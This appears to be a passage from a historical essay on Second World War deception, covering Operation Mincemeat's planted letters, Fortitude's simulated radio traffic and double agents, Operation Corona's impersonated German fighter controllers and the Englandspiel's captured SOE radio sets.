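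Von Roenne did compare the letters with other information at one point. German intelligence knew that two brigades of the 56th Division were still fighting at Enfidaville in Tunisia. A sceptic might have asked why London had chosen a division in the middle of a battle for an early landing in Greece, but von Roenne used the fact to estimate the date. He wrote that the brigades would need time to rest and embark, so Germany probably had at least two or three weeks to reinforce the Greek coast.

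He also considered whether the British knew that the Germans had read the letters, in which case they might change their plans. He thought they might not know. A British consul had been present when Spanish officials examined the papers, and an Abwehr officer had inspected the resealed envelopes. He therefore proposed that Germany pretend to be increasingly worried about Sicily, so that the British would go ahead with the landings in Greece and Sardinia.

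He judged that the circumstances of the discovery and the letters themselves were "absolutely convincing proof" that the letters were reliable. But he knew the circumstances only at second hand, from the Abwehr in Madrid. A report on a second meeting with a Spanish contact, held on 10 May, had not yet reached Berlin. No German had examined the body, and the Germans had kept the original letters for only an hour, too short for forensic tests. His department was normally wary of uncorroborated Abwehr reports.

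Some of these checks would have been difficult. The body was already in a Spanish grave, and digging it up could have alerted the British consul. Von Roenne also wanted as few people as possible to know of the letters to protect the source, but this kept the letters from people who might have doubted them.

Macintyre argues that the people who handled the letters had personal reasons to accept them. Clauss had his reputation to protect. Kühlenthal had Jewish ancestry and worked among men who would have killed him for it, and an intelligence triumph made him safer. Von Roenne hated Hitler, and Macintyre thinks it "quite possible" that he never believed the letters and passed them on to damage the German war effort. This would explain why a cautious analyst expressed such certainty. Another possible explanation is that tired intelligence staffs commonly overrate spectacular finds. His assessment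 cannot settle whether he was fooled, because an officer who wanted to mislead Hitler would have written much the same thing.

His private opinion may not have mattered much. By that stage of the war only Hitler could settle rival claims on German forces, according to *The Italo-German Alliance*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history. Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, who commanded German troops in Italy, correctly believed that the plans were a hoax and that the Allies would land in Sicily, but Hitler decided where the divisions went.

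### Feedback

While the letters were still in Spanish hands, Haselden and Alan Hillgarth, the British naval attaché in Madrid, exchanged telegrams about them in a cipher that the British knew the Germans had broken. London had scripted the telegrams, including orders for Haselden to recover the briefcase at all costs. Like the false wireless messages before Beersheba, the telegrams gave the enemy false evidence that the planted papers were genuine.

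Before sealing the letters, the planners had placed a black eyelash inside. It was missing when the papers came back to London. Forensic examiners found fibres damaged by more than one folding, and when the wet paper dried, it curled into the roll the Spanish had made to pull it out of the envelope. The British now knew that somebody had read the letters, but they had no proof yet that the Germans had read or believed them.

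The British concealed what they had found. Another telegram in the broken cipher assured Haselden that nobody had opened the envelopes, and Hillgarth leaked the same news to Spaniards who sympathised with Germany. Von Roenne had been hoping for this reassurance.

On 14 May British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a German message, sent two days earlier, that warned of an invasion in the Balkans with a feint against the Dodecanese. Intelligence from such messages was called Ultra. Nye's letter contained the same pairing, which linked the warning to the planted papers. A senior staff officer told Churchill, who was in the United States, that the Germans had swallowed Mincemeat "rod, line and sinker".

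Ultra would also have been the best protection against the counter-deception von Roenne advised. If the Germans had made a show of reinforcing Sicily, a British staff relying on photographs and agents might have concluded that the letters had failed. Reading German orders gave the British a better chance of recognising such a show. Bacon compared six Allied deceptions and lists seven reasons for their success, including feedback of this quality and Allied control of all the main channels through which the Germans got information.

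To keep up the pretence, the planners had Martin's name printed in The Times casualty list on 4 June, where a German checking the story might look for it. By coincidence, the same issue named two other officers lost in an aircraft at sea.

### Where the Germans sent their forces

On 12 May Hitler ordered that measures for Sardinia and the Peloponnese should "take precedence over everything else", according to Damn Interesting's *Mincemeat and the Imaginary Man*. Two days later he met Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the German navy, who had just returned from Rome. Dönitz recorded that Hitler disagreed with Benito Mussolini, the Italian leader, who thought Sicily was the most likely target. Hitler believed the captured "Anglo-Saxon order" confirmed the assumption that the main attacks would fall on Sardinia and the Peloponnese.

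Hitler sent the experienced 1st Panzer Division from France to Salonika in northern Greece. British codebreakers read the order on 21 May. The number of German divisions rose from one to eight in Greece and from eight to eighteen in the Balkans as a whole, which presumably includes Greece. By the end of June the number of German troops on Sardinia had doubled to 10,000. Torpedo boats left Sicily for the Greek islands.

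The Allies landed in Sicily on the night of 9 July. Four hours into the invasion, twenty-one German aircraft took off from the island to reinforce Sardinia. Hitler still expected the main attack in the Balkans, so later in July he sent Erwin Rommel to Salonika to prepare the region's defence.

### How much the letters achieved

Some of the public account came from the planners, including Montagu. He wrote *The Man Who Never Was* in a weekend, and it appeared in 1953 after the Joint Intelligence Committee had vetted it, as Macintyre notes in *Operation Mincemeat*. Montagu could not disclose that the British had confirmed their success by reading German ciphers. He also presented the operation as a one-off adventure and left out the rest of Barclay, so readers could easily credit the corpse with results that a fictitious army and double agents had helped to produce.

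Germany sent two divisions to Sicily, one to Sardinia and an SS brigade to Corsica, according to a British despatch in The London Gazette. Sicily, which the letters dismissed as a decoy, therefore got more of these reinforcements than Sardinia, which they hinted was a target. About 65,000 Germans held off some 400,000 Allied troops in Sicily long enough to evacuate many of their own men to the mainland. A common version of the story nonetheless has the Germans leaving the island nearly undefended. In *Controlling the information space*, an article for the U.S. Army, Struve (2026) imagines the confusion of "the few German soldiers who remained in Sicily".

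Mussolini was partly responsible for the size of the garrison, and he did not need a planted letter to turn German divisions away. When Dönitz visited him on 13 May, Mussolini said he had accepted only three of the five divisions Hitler had offered. A German record, *The Trip of the Commander in Chief, Navy, to Rome*, notes that the refusal surprised Dönitz. Mussolini wanted the three divisions to bring six armoured battalions, three for Sicily, two for Sardinia and one for southern Italy.

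Mussolini also reasoned better than Hitler. He thought Sicily was in the greatest danger because British newspapers kept repeating that an open route through the Mediterranean would free two million tons of shipping. These publicly sold newspapers were a better guide to the invasion target than the secret letters, which pointed elsewhere.

The letters cannot have created the expectation of an attack on Sardinia. The *War Diary of the German Naval Staff* (Office of Naval Intelligence, 1948), an American translation, records that on 1 May the Italian navy was already keeping submarines off Sardinia because it expected a landing there. The fisherman had found the body only the day before, and the Germans did not see the letters until a week later. On 12 May, in Rome, the Italian Admiralty told Dönitz that Sardinia would come first and that an invasion of Sicily might follow after 22 June. A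 German admiral, Wagner, also leaned towards Sardinia because Sicily had stronger defences and the enemy had always attacked the weakest point.

The record of that conference describes Greece as hard to supply, with 600,000 men depending on sea transport, and contains no mention of a landing there. The fear of an invasion of Greece was mainly Hitler's. Michael Howard, who wrote the official history of British strategic deception, concluded that Mincemeat and Barclay had less effect on the campaign than Hitler's "congenital obsession with the Balkans".

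Howard also described Mincemeat as "perhaps the most successful single deception operation of the entire war". The two judgements are compatible, because the success of the deception is a separate question from how many divisions moved because of it. The deception worked at every step, from the beach to Hitler's conference table, and the British could follow its progress. The praise has been repeated more widely than the qualification. The Washington Times reports the official history's verdict without the "perhaps". *Deathly Deception*, Publishers Weekly's review of Smyth's book, says that the operation has "few rivals and no superiors" as a strategic success.

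Hitler had other reasons for his deployments. The military historian Jon Latimer points to his distrust of the Italians and his reluctance to risk German troops beside an army that might be about to surrender. The Germans began planning for an Italian collapse as early as May. Italian troops made up much of the occupation force in Greece, so fear of a collapse could have led Germany to send divisions there even without the threat of a landing. British agents and Greek partisans were also attacking roads and railways in Greece that summer as part of the wider deception, which gave the Germans another reason to send troops.

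Macintyre writes that the operation's exact effect is impossible to calculate, but he compares the campaign with Allied forecasts. The British had expected 10,000 killed or wounded in the first week and suffered about a seventh of that. The navy had feared losing 300 ships and lost 12, and a campaign planned for 90 days took 38. The deception may not explain all of the difference, because cautious planners tend to overestimate losses and poor Italian morale would also have helped. *The Great Escape*, an American military thesis, treats the same 38 days as a skilful Axis defence that frustrated hopes of a quick conquest and ended in a successful evacuation.

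Hitler suspended his offensive at Kursk, in Russia, on 13 July, partly because of Soviet resistance. Smyth argues that he also wanted to free troops for the landing he still expected in the Balkans. If so, the false belief was still influencing German strategy after the Allies had landed in Sicily.

The easiest claim to defend is the narrower one that the letters made Hitler's existing fear for the Balkans more specific by naming two beaches and two real British divisions. They also gave him a reason to treat evidence about Sicily as part of a trick. That could explain why he overruled Mussolini, who correctly expected an attack on Sicily, and why he kept his attention on Greece after the landings. It is harder to say how many of the ten extra divisions would have gone to the Balkans without the letters.

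Barclay's invented armies led the German high command to overestimate Allied strength in the eastern Mediterranean by 100 per cent, and the Germans continued to believe the inflated figures for the rest of the war. Bacon notes that this belief made later Allied deceptions in the Mediterranean easier.

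## Operation Fortitude's radio traffic, 1944

In the spring of 1944 the Allies were preparing to land in Normandy, and Operation Fortitude was their plan to make the Germans expect them elsewhere. Fortitude North threatened Norway with an invented army in Scotland. Fortitude South threatened the Pas-de-Calais, the part of the French coast nearest to England, with an army group in south-east England. The planners wanted the Calais threat to outlast the real landing, so that German divisions would stay there waiting for a second, larger one.

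Fortitude's planners relied mainly on double agents and on radio messages sent for German stations to intercept. Because the enemy is already listening, a false message can reach him without a patrol finding it or a Spanish official handing it over. His analysts then piece together their conclusion from small clues, and people tend to trust what they have worked out for themselves.

### How listeners locate an army

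*German Radio Intelligence* (Praun, 1950), a study written for the U.S. Army by the German signals general Albert Praun, describes how the Germans intercepted enemy radio traffic. By Praun's count, about 12,000 of the German army's signal troops were doing this work towards the end of the war. They mattered more as the Germans lost aircraft, agents and prisoners as sources. The website All World Wars reproduces his chapters on Britain and France.

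The listeners learned much without reading the messages. A headquarters and the units below it usually share a frequency, forming a net, and each station has a call sign. If one station calls four others in turn and each answers, a listener can sketch a headquarters with four subordinates. If some of those four run nets of their own, he has probably found a corps and its divisions. Until 1942 the British made this easy by giving related stations related call signs, such as fba, fbae and fbb.

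Direction finding locates the stations. One receiver gives a bearing, a line on the map along which the transmitter must lie. A second receiver some distance away gives another line, and the transmitter is near the point where they cross. Before the invasion of Sicily, German listeners had only one team in position when they overheard a British report of a successful landing. The bearing suggested the south coast of Sicily, but the line also passed through some islands off Africa, where the British were holding an exercise.

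The volume and timing of radio traffic give away intentions. More messages mean more troops or more activity, and a sudden silence may mean that an attack is near. In March 1943 the Germans overheard a message reminding a British battalion in Tunisia to keep radio silence until 10 p.m. on the 16th. The British attacked that evening, and the defenders were ready.

Careless operators revealed more by naming towns and units in plain language. By Praun's account, German listeners in 1940 compiled a full list of the British field army, down to its battalions, before they had solved any coded messages. In 1944 an American airborne division disappeared from the radio traffic in southern Italy. About three weeks later, a station in England sent a message about a paternity case that a girl in the United States was pursuing against a soldier, whose shipment number matched the missing division's. Further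 listening confirmed that the division was in England.

The slips of 1940 had been so frequent that the listeners at first suspected deception. They dropped the idea partly because they thought no enemy would break his own rules so badly on purpose, and partly because messages they decoded later agreed with their list. They were right that time, but the decoded messages came from the same British radios as the slips, so a British staff that controlled both could have made them agree.

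### Imitating a corps

German stations across the Channel could always identify the command nets in a British exercise. They rarely heard the smaller units' nets and never heard the tanks. An imitator therefore had to reproduce only the small part of an army's traffic that carried across the Channel.

A fictional corps of three divisions, each with three brigades, would take sixteen transmitters. The corps headquarters and its three divisions make one net of four stations, and each division makes another net of four with its brigades. If the transmitters were placed at believable distances from each other and worked to a script, they could produce much the same calls and bearings as a real corps of some 50,000 men.

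Rommel had done this in the desert, using several radio stations to imitate large forces far to the south, as if he meant to encircle the British. According to Praun, the British repeatedly sent tanks and guns to meet these forces, and once an armoured division, apparently without checking from the air. On another occasion, the Germans missed a real British armoured division moving south because it had kept complete radio silence for several weeks.

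The British also learned what German listeners looked for. When they broke through at El Alamein in October 1942, they captured the files of Rommel's intercept company, including its analyses of British traffic. Praun described this as a loss for Germany, because the British corrected their mistakes. The files would also have been useful to anyone who wanted to imitate those mistakes in false traffic.

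### The armies in Scotland and Kent

Fortitude North revived the Fourth Army, which had been invented for a deception the previous year, and put its headquarters at Edinburgh Castle. It had two British corps and the American XV Corps, which was real but was given some imaginary units. Its radio programme, Operation Skye, began on 22 March 1944 under Colonel Roderick Macleod and was in full operation by 6 April. The aim was to keep nine German divisions in Norway that might otherwise have gone to France, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Operation Bodyguard*, an exhibit based on Macleod's papers. British broadcasters helped by broadcasting football scores and wedding announcements for the fictional troops.

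The best-known messages from Scotland are requests for equipment and instructors. In *Bodyguard of Lies* (1975), the journalist Anthony Cave Brown quoted one in which a division asked for 1,800 pairs of crampons and as many ski bindings. In another, a corps asked for instructors it had been promised in the Bilgeri method of climbing rock faces. Historians have treated parts of Cave Brown's book with caution, but the requests show the method clearly. Neither mentions Norway, but a German who read them could infer that it was the target, because a division in Scotland would need crampons in few other places under German control. A German who could not read a message would learn only that a station had sent one.

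Fortitude South took longer to settle. An early version included ten divisions for Calais, six of them fictional. Colonel David Strangeways ran deception for General Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the landing forces. Strangeways objected that the Germans would not easily accept so many new divisions and would doubt that Montgomery could manage two invasions at once. At a meeting on 23 February he tore up a copy of the plan and said he would rewrite it.

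Strangeways's version needed few invented troops. The First United States Army Group (FUSAG) already existed as a skeleton headquarters, and the Germans had learned of it from intercepted radio. Strangeways gave it a commander, General George Patton, whom the Germans rated highly, and a list of mostly real formations. He misled the Germans about where those formations were and what they were for. He had little interest in dummy tanks because so few German aircraft could cross England to look. The dummy landing craft on the east and south-east coasts were made of wood and canvas, and were so light that wind and rain overturned many of them.

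### The signallers

Ricklefs, a U.S. Army major, writes in *Fortitude South*, an article in an intelligence bulletin, that the American 3103rd Signal Battalion produced much of the traffic. Many of its men could not send messages in a style familiar to the enemy, so the battalion recorded the traffic of real exercises on magnetic wire, then a new medium, and wrote scripts to send the messages at the right moments. Ricklefs credits a British partner, the "3118th Signal Service Group", but the name looks American and may be a mistake. The Eisenhower Foundation (2025) says the 5th Wireless Group used machines to play back recorded messages.

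Real radio units sent a steady flow of messages for the fictitious divisions, some in cipher and some not. The operators mixed these with true messages about the troops assembling in south-western England for the actual invasion. This protected the false messages, because a listener who checked a sample could easily have picked a true one.

Documents published on Staybehinds, a site about Britain's secret wartime networks, set dates for periods of radio silence as well as periods of intense wireless activity. A listener would have concluded that a unit had been in one place and was now moving. The site's researchers think, but are not certain, that the documents belong to Fortitude.

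### Garbo and the other agents

While the signallers worked, British intelligence sent the Germans false reports through Germany's own spies. In *Operation Fortitude*, a paper for the U.S. Air Force, Tavares (2001) counts 21 agents whom the Germans sent to prepare for a planned German invasion of Britain. Twenty were caught or gave themselves up, and the other killed himself. MI5 persuaded many of the captured agents to keep reporting under its control. The Twenty Committee, which had backed Mincemeat, chose what true and false information they could pass on.

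The most important agent, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol whom the British called Garbo, had volunteered to spy for Britain. The British embassy in Madrid turned him away, so he offered his services to the Germans, told them he was going to England, and settled in Lisbon instead. There he wrote 39 reports from a guidebook, a map and books on naval and military terms, while British officials in the city repeatedly refused his help. One report described a nonexistent convoy sailing from Liverpool to Malta, and British codebreakers found German submarines preparing to attack it. After that the British took him on and brought him to London.

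By 1944 Garbo had 27 sub-agents, all imaginary. He could blame any mistake on one of them, and MI5 could remove an awkward one by inventing a fatal illness or an arrest. Another agent, a Polish air force officer codenamed Brutus, had agreed to spy for the Germans after they captured him, then offered himself to MI5 when he reached England.

The agents reported sleeve badges and vehicle markings rather than a plan to invade Calais, and German analysts used these details to work out which divisions were where. The reports from central southern England were largely accurate. In the south-west, where many of the invasion troops were waiting, the agents reported few soldiers, and in the south-east they reported the formations that Strangeways wanted the Germans to believe were there. Google Arts & Culture notes that when the real fleet sailed, Garbo sent his controllers an urgent warning, timed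 to arrive too late to be useful. The warning protected his credibility for the message he sent two days after the landing, in which he argued that Normandy was a diversion.

The planners used no radio traffic for at least one invented unit, the U.S. 55th Infantry Division, which was supposed to be in Iceland. Iceland was too far away for simulated traffic to be useful, so the Germans heard about the division only through controlled agents.

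Michael Howard, the official historian, explained why the Abwehr accepted so much false information in a passage quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*. He described its officers in Lisbon, Madrid and Stockholm as fiddling their expenses and feeling that they earned their keep as long as they sent in some kind of information. Such officers had little to gain by asking whether their best spies were real.

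### Where the Germans got their picture

The Germans already saw Calais as a target because it offered the shortest crossing and the shortest road to Germany. Ricklefs points out that Hitler had planned to use the same route in the opposite direction in 1940. Hitler had also worried about Norway since British raids there in 1941. By late spring 1944 he had 13 army divisions there, but it is difficult to say how many stayed because of the imaginary army in Scotland.

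However, the German command did not expect the first attack at Calais. Chris Intel Corner's *German intelligence on operation Overlord* (2012), a blog essay that quotes wartime files and interrogations, collects the evidence. In April or May, Hitler's headquarters told the western command that he had definite information of a danger to Normandy. The Germans moved the 91st Division and several smaller units there, more than 14,000 men in all. Three of the four panzer divisions ready for action in the west were near Normandy, and only one was near Calais.

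On 27 May Hitler told the Japanese ambassador that he expected diversions in several places and then a serious attack on Normandy or Brittany, probably followed by the main invasion near Calais. The Allies read the ambassador's report before the landing. Fortitude had failed to draw German attention away from Normandy, but Hitler did expect a second landing, which was the part of the deception that mattered most after 6 June.

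Real Allied traffic may have helped draw German attention to Normandy. In April and May, German listeners noticed British tactical air units moving to the area around Portsmouth and Reading. They also found large numbers of American transport aircraft near Exeter and Aldermaston and farther north. One German army unit decoded 1,119 messages from an American field cipher machine in those two months. The Luftwaffe's listeners concluded that the danger lay anywhere between Calais and Cherbourg.

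Bacon's point that the Allies controlled all the main channels holds only partly for Fortitude. They thoroughly controlled the German spies in Britain, but not all the radio traffic. An army of that size has to train and communicate, and each real unit that used its radio gave the Germans some genuine information.

False information did the most damage to the German count of Allied divisions. Weapons and Warfare's *Dummy landing craft* describes a German map of 15 May 1944, later captured in Italy, that put most of the Allied forces in eastern Britain. The blog traces the map's imaginary units to fifteen months of detail from the agents Brutus, Garbo and Tate. A week before the map's date, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, had written that the shipping the Germans had seen could carry 12 or 13 divisions. Allowing for unobserved ports, he expected at least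 20 in the first wave, plus airborne troops. Montgomery had 37 divisions for the whole campaign. Historians' figures differ, but they usually put the German estimate of all Allied divisions in Britain between 75 and 90 and the true number at about 50.

A surplus of that size makes a second invasion look possible. A commander who thinks the Allies have 50 divisions and sees 20 of them in Normandy can assume the rest will probably follow, but if he thinks they have 80, he has to consider whether some are meant for a landing elsewhere.

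### The quarrel over the radio

Ricklefs gives signals deception a major role in Fortitude South, and the Eisenhower Foundation also credits the radio traffic with leading the Germans towards Calais. Both describe in detail what the Allies transmitted but give much less evidence of what anyone in Germany concluded from it. When Ricklefs does show a German commander relying on a source, it is the agent Garbo, whose reports Rundstedt cited in his accounts of meetings with Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the high command.

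Roger Hesketh, a British colonel, served on Ops (B), the deception staff at Eisenhower's headquarters, and after the war wrote its secret history, finished in 1949 in an edition of fifty copies. He credited a handful of controlled agents with the success of both Fortitude North and Fortitude South. He found no evidence that wireless deception or visual displays had contributed to Fortitude North, and the Germans may not have been listening to the frequencies that Macleod's signallers used. An undated official paper reproduced by History Commons makes nearly as strong a claim, that the Germans fought the battle of Normandy "largely on the basis of the information supplied by two agents", presumably Garbo and Brutus.

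Hesketh was not a neutral judge, because Ops (B) had quarrelled with Strangeways over the plan and lost, and Strangeways's unit was responsible for the radio in the south. But Hesketh worked from German records, and his view fits what Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, said after the war. According to an interrogation report quoted by Chris Intel Corner, Jodl said signals intelligence had provided very little definite information about the invasion. The listeners thought the main attack would probably come at Cherbourg, with a second one in the Pas-de-Calais.

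Praun's evidence is harder to interpret. He wrote that before the invasion his service recognised no radio deceptions, which might mean that the imitation was very good or that the listeners never heard much of it. He added that they had already identified about 95 per cent of the units that landed in Normandy. That figure does not show how many units on their list were imaginary, since a list with every real division and thirty false ones would score 100 per cent.

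He also claimed that his service had argued against a second landing. Soon after 6 June, the head of radio intelligence in the west compared the units in Normandy with those his stations had previously found in Britain, and concluded that most of the Allied forces were already ashore and too few remained for another invasion. If that is accurate, the invented formations had not fooled the radio analysts, and the belief in a second landing came from elsewhere. Jodl's staff disagreed and kept the Fifteenth Army near Calais. Ricklefs dates its first partial release to 28 July.

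Praun's account is open to doubt. He was defending his own branch six years later, and he complained that Jodl and Hitler had ignored its unwelcome reports. He also said that the army's western intelligence department, which had vouched for the Mincemeat letters, agreed that no second landing was coming. That is hard to reconcile with the inflated estimates of Allied strength, which were largely the department's work.

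Even if the false traffic persuaded nobody, the plan may still have needed it. On the night of the invasion and in the days after, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists to suggest landings in other places. Praun's listeners dismissed one of these drops, over Brittany, because there was no Allied radio traffic in the area. An army group in Kent without any signals would have been open to the same objection, even if Garbo's sub-agents claimed to have seen its badges. German analysts would have had evidence, from a source MI5 did not run, that something was wrong. Strangeways's operators prevented this by supplying the signals. Their contribution would leave almost no trace in captured files, because analysts seldom record that they found nothing suspicious. The lack of evidence that Hesketh noticed is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that the radio in the south mattered than it first appears.

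In a passage quoted by Coldspur, Hesketh found it strange that the German command "could have been so fatally misled on such slender evidence". His explanation was that strategic deception works in a field that the enemy can seldom enter, where the two armies never meet. Rommel's officers at Alam el Halfa could test a map by driving across the ground, but the Fifteenth Army could not send anyone to inspect Kent. Nor could German listeners use the radio traffic to test the agents' reports, because the Allies were producing both.

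The German command seems never to have discovered the deception. When Allied interrogators questioned Jodl after the war, he apparently still believed that the troops in south-east England had been real. According to History Commons, so far as the Germans suspected any trick, they thought the Allies had stationed real divisions there and had always meant to send them to Normandy.

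## False orders and captured radio sets, 1942–1944

The signallers who simulated Fortitude's imaginary armies sent messages for German analysts to overhear. Other operators in Britain had been speaking directly to German airmen since October 1943. In Operation Corona, they posed as the ground controllers who told Luftwaffe night fighters where to fly. German intelligence officers in the Netherlands had begun tricking London in a similar way in spring 1942. They used the radio sets of captured British agents to ask for more men and weapons, which the British sent by parachute.

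False orders and messages sent over captured radio sets are the closest historical matches to a planted instruction. The false map at Alam el Halfa could only suggest a route, but a controller's order told a pilot where to go, and pilots normally obeyed. Whether a pilot should obey depended on authentication, which means checking that a message came from its apparent sender.

### Rival controllers over Germany

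By the autumn of 1943 British bombers were dropping clouds of aluminium foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. German controllers could no longer reliably steer each fighter to a particular bomber, so they broadcast a running commentary to all the fighters in the air on where the bombers were and which city they seemed to be heading for.

On the night of 29 September the commentary was badly wrong, although no impostor was involved. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the Canadian air force's official history, describes how 352 bombers flew to Bochum, in the Ruhr, by a route that made the Germans expect an attack on Bremen. The controller near Bremen sent the fighters there. The city's guns opened fire, apparently at the fighters, and observers mistook the fighters' flares for British target markers. The controller then announced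 that bombs were falling, although the bombers were 120 miles away. A colleague further west tried to correct him, but the controller overruled him. The British lost only 2.6 per cent of their aircraft.

R. V. Jones, a scientist who had pioneered the Royal Air Force's electronic intelligence, explained how such a mistake could grow. A controller guessed a target and sent his fighters to a beacon near it. Listening posts on the ground heard the fighters' engines and could easily take them for British bombers. Their reports then convinced the controller that he had guessed correctly, although the posts had heard the fighters he had sent.

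Jones recommended smaller and shorter raids, because by the time the Germans recovered from their mistake over Bochum, few bombers were left to attack. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, drew a different lesson: German pilots would "take instructions [from] the controller giving the most convincing narrative". If so, the British only had to sound more convincing than the controller who was right, rather than fool the whole German defence.

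### How Corona worked

The British first planned Corona as a powerful jammer, then found that they could broadcast a German voice over the controllers' commentary. At best, the voice would draw fighters away from the bombers' target, and otherwise it would make pilots unsure whom to trust.

Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret*, a page on the history of one of the transmitters, describes the procedure. Listeners at RAF Kingsdown, in Kent, waited for a German controller to come on the air, then passed his frequency to Rugby, in the English Midlands. Engineers there had less than two minutes to tune a transmitter to it. They began with just enough power for a checking station to confirm the frequency, then switched to high power when Kingsdown was ready, so that the signal would seem to come from a German station. German speakers at Kingsdown then gave the pilots misleading instructions. Many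 of these speakers were Jewish refugees from Germany, according to SMU's *Operation Corona*.

A German night-fighter pilot could recognise his controller only by a strong signal on the right frequency, the right code words, orders in the usual form and perhaps a familiar voice. The British copied all of these. They had learned the code words and procedures from three years of listening to German radio, and in October a Belgian agent gave them the positions of every German night-fighter beacon in western Europe. The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told!* (1946), which retold an Air Ministry account, claimed that the British speaker could mimic individual German controllers perfectly, though this may be a victor's exaggeration.

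German crews could recognise a controller only by what they heard on the air, and the British could hear it too. A new password each night would have protected only the first message, because the British would have learned it as soon as the controller spoke it. A pilot could have challenged the controller to give an answer from a printed table, but a controller broadcasting to a hundred or more fighters had no time to answer each one.

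### The first night

Corona began on 22 October 1943, when Bomber Command sent 569 aircraft to Kassel and a few Mosquitoes to Frankfurt as a diversion. A false controller, speaking good German, tried to persuade the German fighters that Frankfurt was the main target. The real controller grew furious and warned his crews to "beware of another voice". When he began to curse, the impostor remarked that the Englishman was now swearing. The controller replied that he was the one swearing, not the Englishman.

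The losses do not support The War Illustrated's report of "chaos" in the German defences by the end of the raid. The Germans had fighters shadowing the bombers across western Europe and equipment that tracked the bombers' own radar. They identified Kassel as soon as bombs began to fall there. By the end of the night they had directed 193 fighters to the city and shot down 43 bombers, or 7.6 per cent. In the terms used earlier, the claim about Frankfurt was false content, and the bombing of Kassel disproved it within minutes.

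An order to land is much harder for a pilot to recognise as false. *Berliner's reel from RAF raids* (Cherrett, 2023) describes how, during a raid on Berlin on 23 November, the British told some German fighters to land because fog was coming and sent others in the wrong direction. A pilot above cloud, with his fuel running down, takes a risk if he stops to question a fog warning. Once he lands, he can no longer see which city is burning, and even if he learns of the trick, he needs time to refuel and climb again.

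### Changing voices

During the same Berlin raid the Germans put a woman on the air as controller, and the British answered at once with a German-speaking woman of their own. They had presumably expected the change and had her ready.

A new controller could have helped only if the crews knew her voice and the British could not copy it. The pilots had never heard her, so any woman with fluent German and the right code words could impersonate her.

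The Germans also tried sending orders in Morse code, speaking for only a few seconds at a time, and playing continuous music that broke off suddenly for an order. The War Illustrated links these measures to a different British system, Airborne Cigar, which jammed the controllers' channels with a warbling noise. From 7 October 1943, the Lancasters of 101 Squadron carried it over Germany, each with an extra German-speaking crewman to find the frequencies in use. The British later jammed the Morse as well. These changes are evidence that jamming hurt the Germans, but only weak evidence that pilots were obeying false orders.

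### What Corona did to bomber losses

The best evidence that Corona worked comes from a raid on Ludwigshafen on 17 November 1943. According to the website Back to Normandy, misleading broadcasts from England made most of the German fighters land early, and the British lost one of their 83 aircraft, a Lancaster.

However, a raid of that size would probably have had low losses anyway. According to the Canadian official history, in three other raids by small forces that autumn, all before Corona began, the British lost 0.8 per cent of their aircraft at Hagen, 2.7 per cent at Munich and 1.2 per cent at Stuttgart. This raid lost one aircraft out of 83, which is also 1.2 per cent. Raids by 500 bombers or more lost about 5 per cent on average. The early landings are better evidence than the loss rate, because landing was what the British had asked for.

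On the next night, 18 November, Bomber Command sent 444 aircraft to Berlin and 395 to Mannheim and Ludwigshafen. Few fighters found the Berlin force, and the Germans shot down nine of its aircraft. Fred Vogels records that they shot down 23 aircraft from the other force, or 5.8 per cent. According to Rugby Radio Station, the British used Corona on every raid from 3 November, so the false controllers were presumably at work on both the 17th and the 18th. If so, on the 18th they either failed to hold the fighters back or helped only the Berlin force.

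Losses also depended on the foil, the jammers, the diversions and the weather. According to Rugby Radio Station, nobody will ever know how many airmen Corona saved. The British ran it until the end of the war, so they evidently thought it worthwhile. It cost little because it used existing transmitters, and it put no British aircrew at risk.

### The captured sets in the Netherlands

Britain created the Special Operations Executive (SOE) in 1940 to support sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. In November 1941, SOE parachuted its first two Dutch agents into the Netherlands. The Germans caught the radio operator, Huub Lauwers, on 6 March 1942 and the saboteur, Thijs Taconis, three days later. Major Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr, working with Joseph Schreieder of the SS intelligence service, persuaded Lauwers to keep transmitting to London. The Germans called the operation Englandspiel,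 the England game.

The Germans already knew much about SOE's codes. In 1941 they had arrested an agent of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, with many coded messages, from which a German cryptographer had worked out the cipher system. SOE depended on MI6 for its ciphers at that time.

Lauwers sent requests for more agents and supplies, and SOE agreed. London arranged each drop over the captured set, so German police could wait at the landing ground. They arrested the first arrival, Nol Baatsen, on 27 March, and by the summer they were arresting agents as soon as they landed. Some agents brought radios, which gave Giskes more sets. Posing as the agents, Giskes's men reported sabotage that had not happened and resistance groups that did not exist. Whenever London asked for an agent to return, the Germans invented an accident to explain why he could not.

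The Germans caught 54 agents from England in this way, and 50 of them were executed or died in concentration camps, most at Mauthausen in September 1944. The Germans also took hundreds of tons of arms and explosives meant for the Dutch resistance. They played similar radio games against SOE in France.

### The missing checks

Unlike the night-fighter pilots, SOE had a proper way to authenticate messages. Each agent agreed with London on deliberate mistakes, called security checks, to make in every message. Only the agent and SOE knew what they were. If the mistakes were missing, the sender was either an impostor or an agent working under guard. The device was good because a captor reading over the agent's shoulder would not know that anything was missing.

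Lauwers left out both his checks, as he had been trained to do, and London accepted the messages as genuine. He then worked the letters CAU and GHT into the beginning and end of his messages, and nobody in London took notice. Other captured operators also left out their checks.

A missing check was easy to excuse, because agents worked in haste and fear, often with poor reception, and one who was still free could forget to make the deliberate mistakes that served as his checks. If he forgot in one message out of five, a single message without checks would prove very little, but ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in ten million times. A staff that excused each message separately could therefore miss the strong evidence in the series as a whole. The only innocent explanation left would be that the agent had never learned his checks, and London could have tested that.

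By his own later account, Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, ran tests. He noticed that messages from the Netherlands, unlike those from every other country, contained no coding errors, and concluded that skilled German cryptographers were encoding them in comfort. The false messages lacked both the deliberate mistakes and the accidental ones that real agents made. In one test, a British operator ended a transmission with "HH", for *Heil Hitler*, the usual German sign-off, and the other station sent "HH" straight back. Marks also sent a message so badly garbled that no ordinary agent could have decoded it, and the reply showed that someone had decoded it.

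Marks told his superior, who ordered him not to discuss it. In January 1943 he reported to SOE's leaders that the Germans held all or nearly all the agents in the Netherlands. Between then and the end of May at least fifteen more people parachuted straight into German hands.

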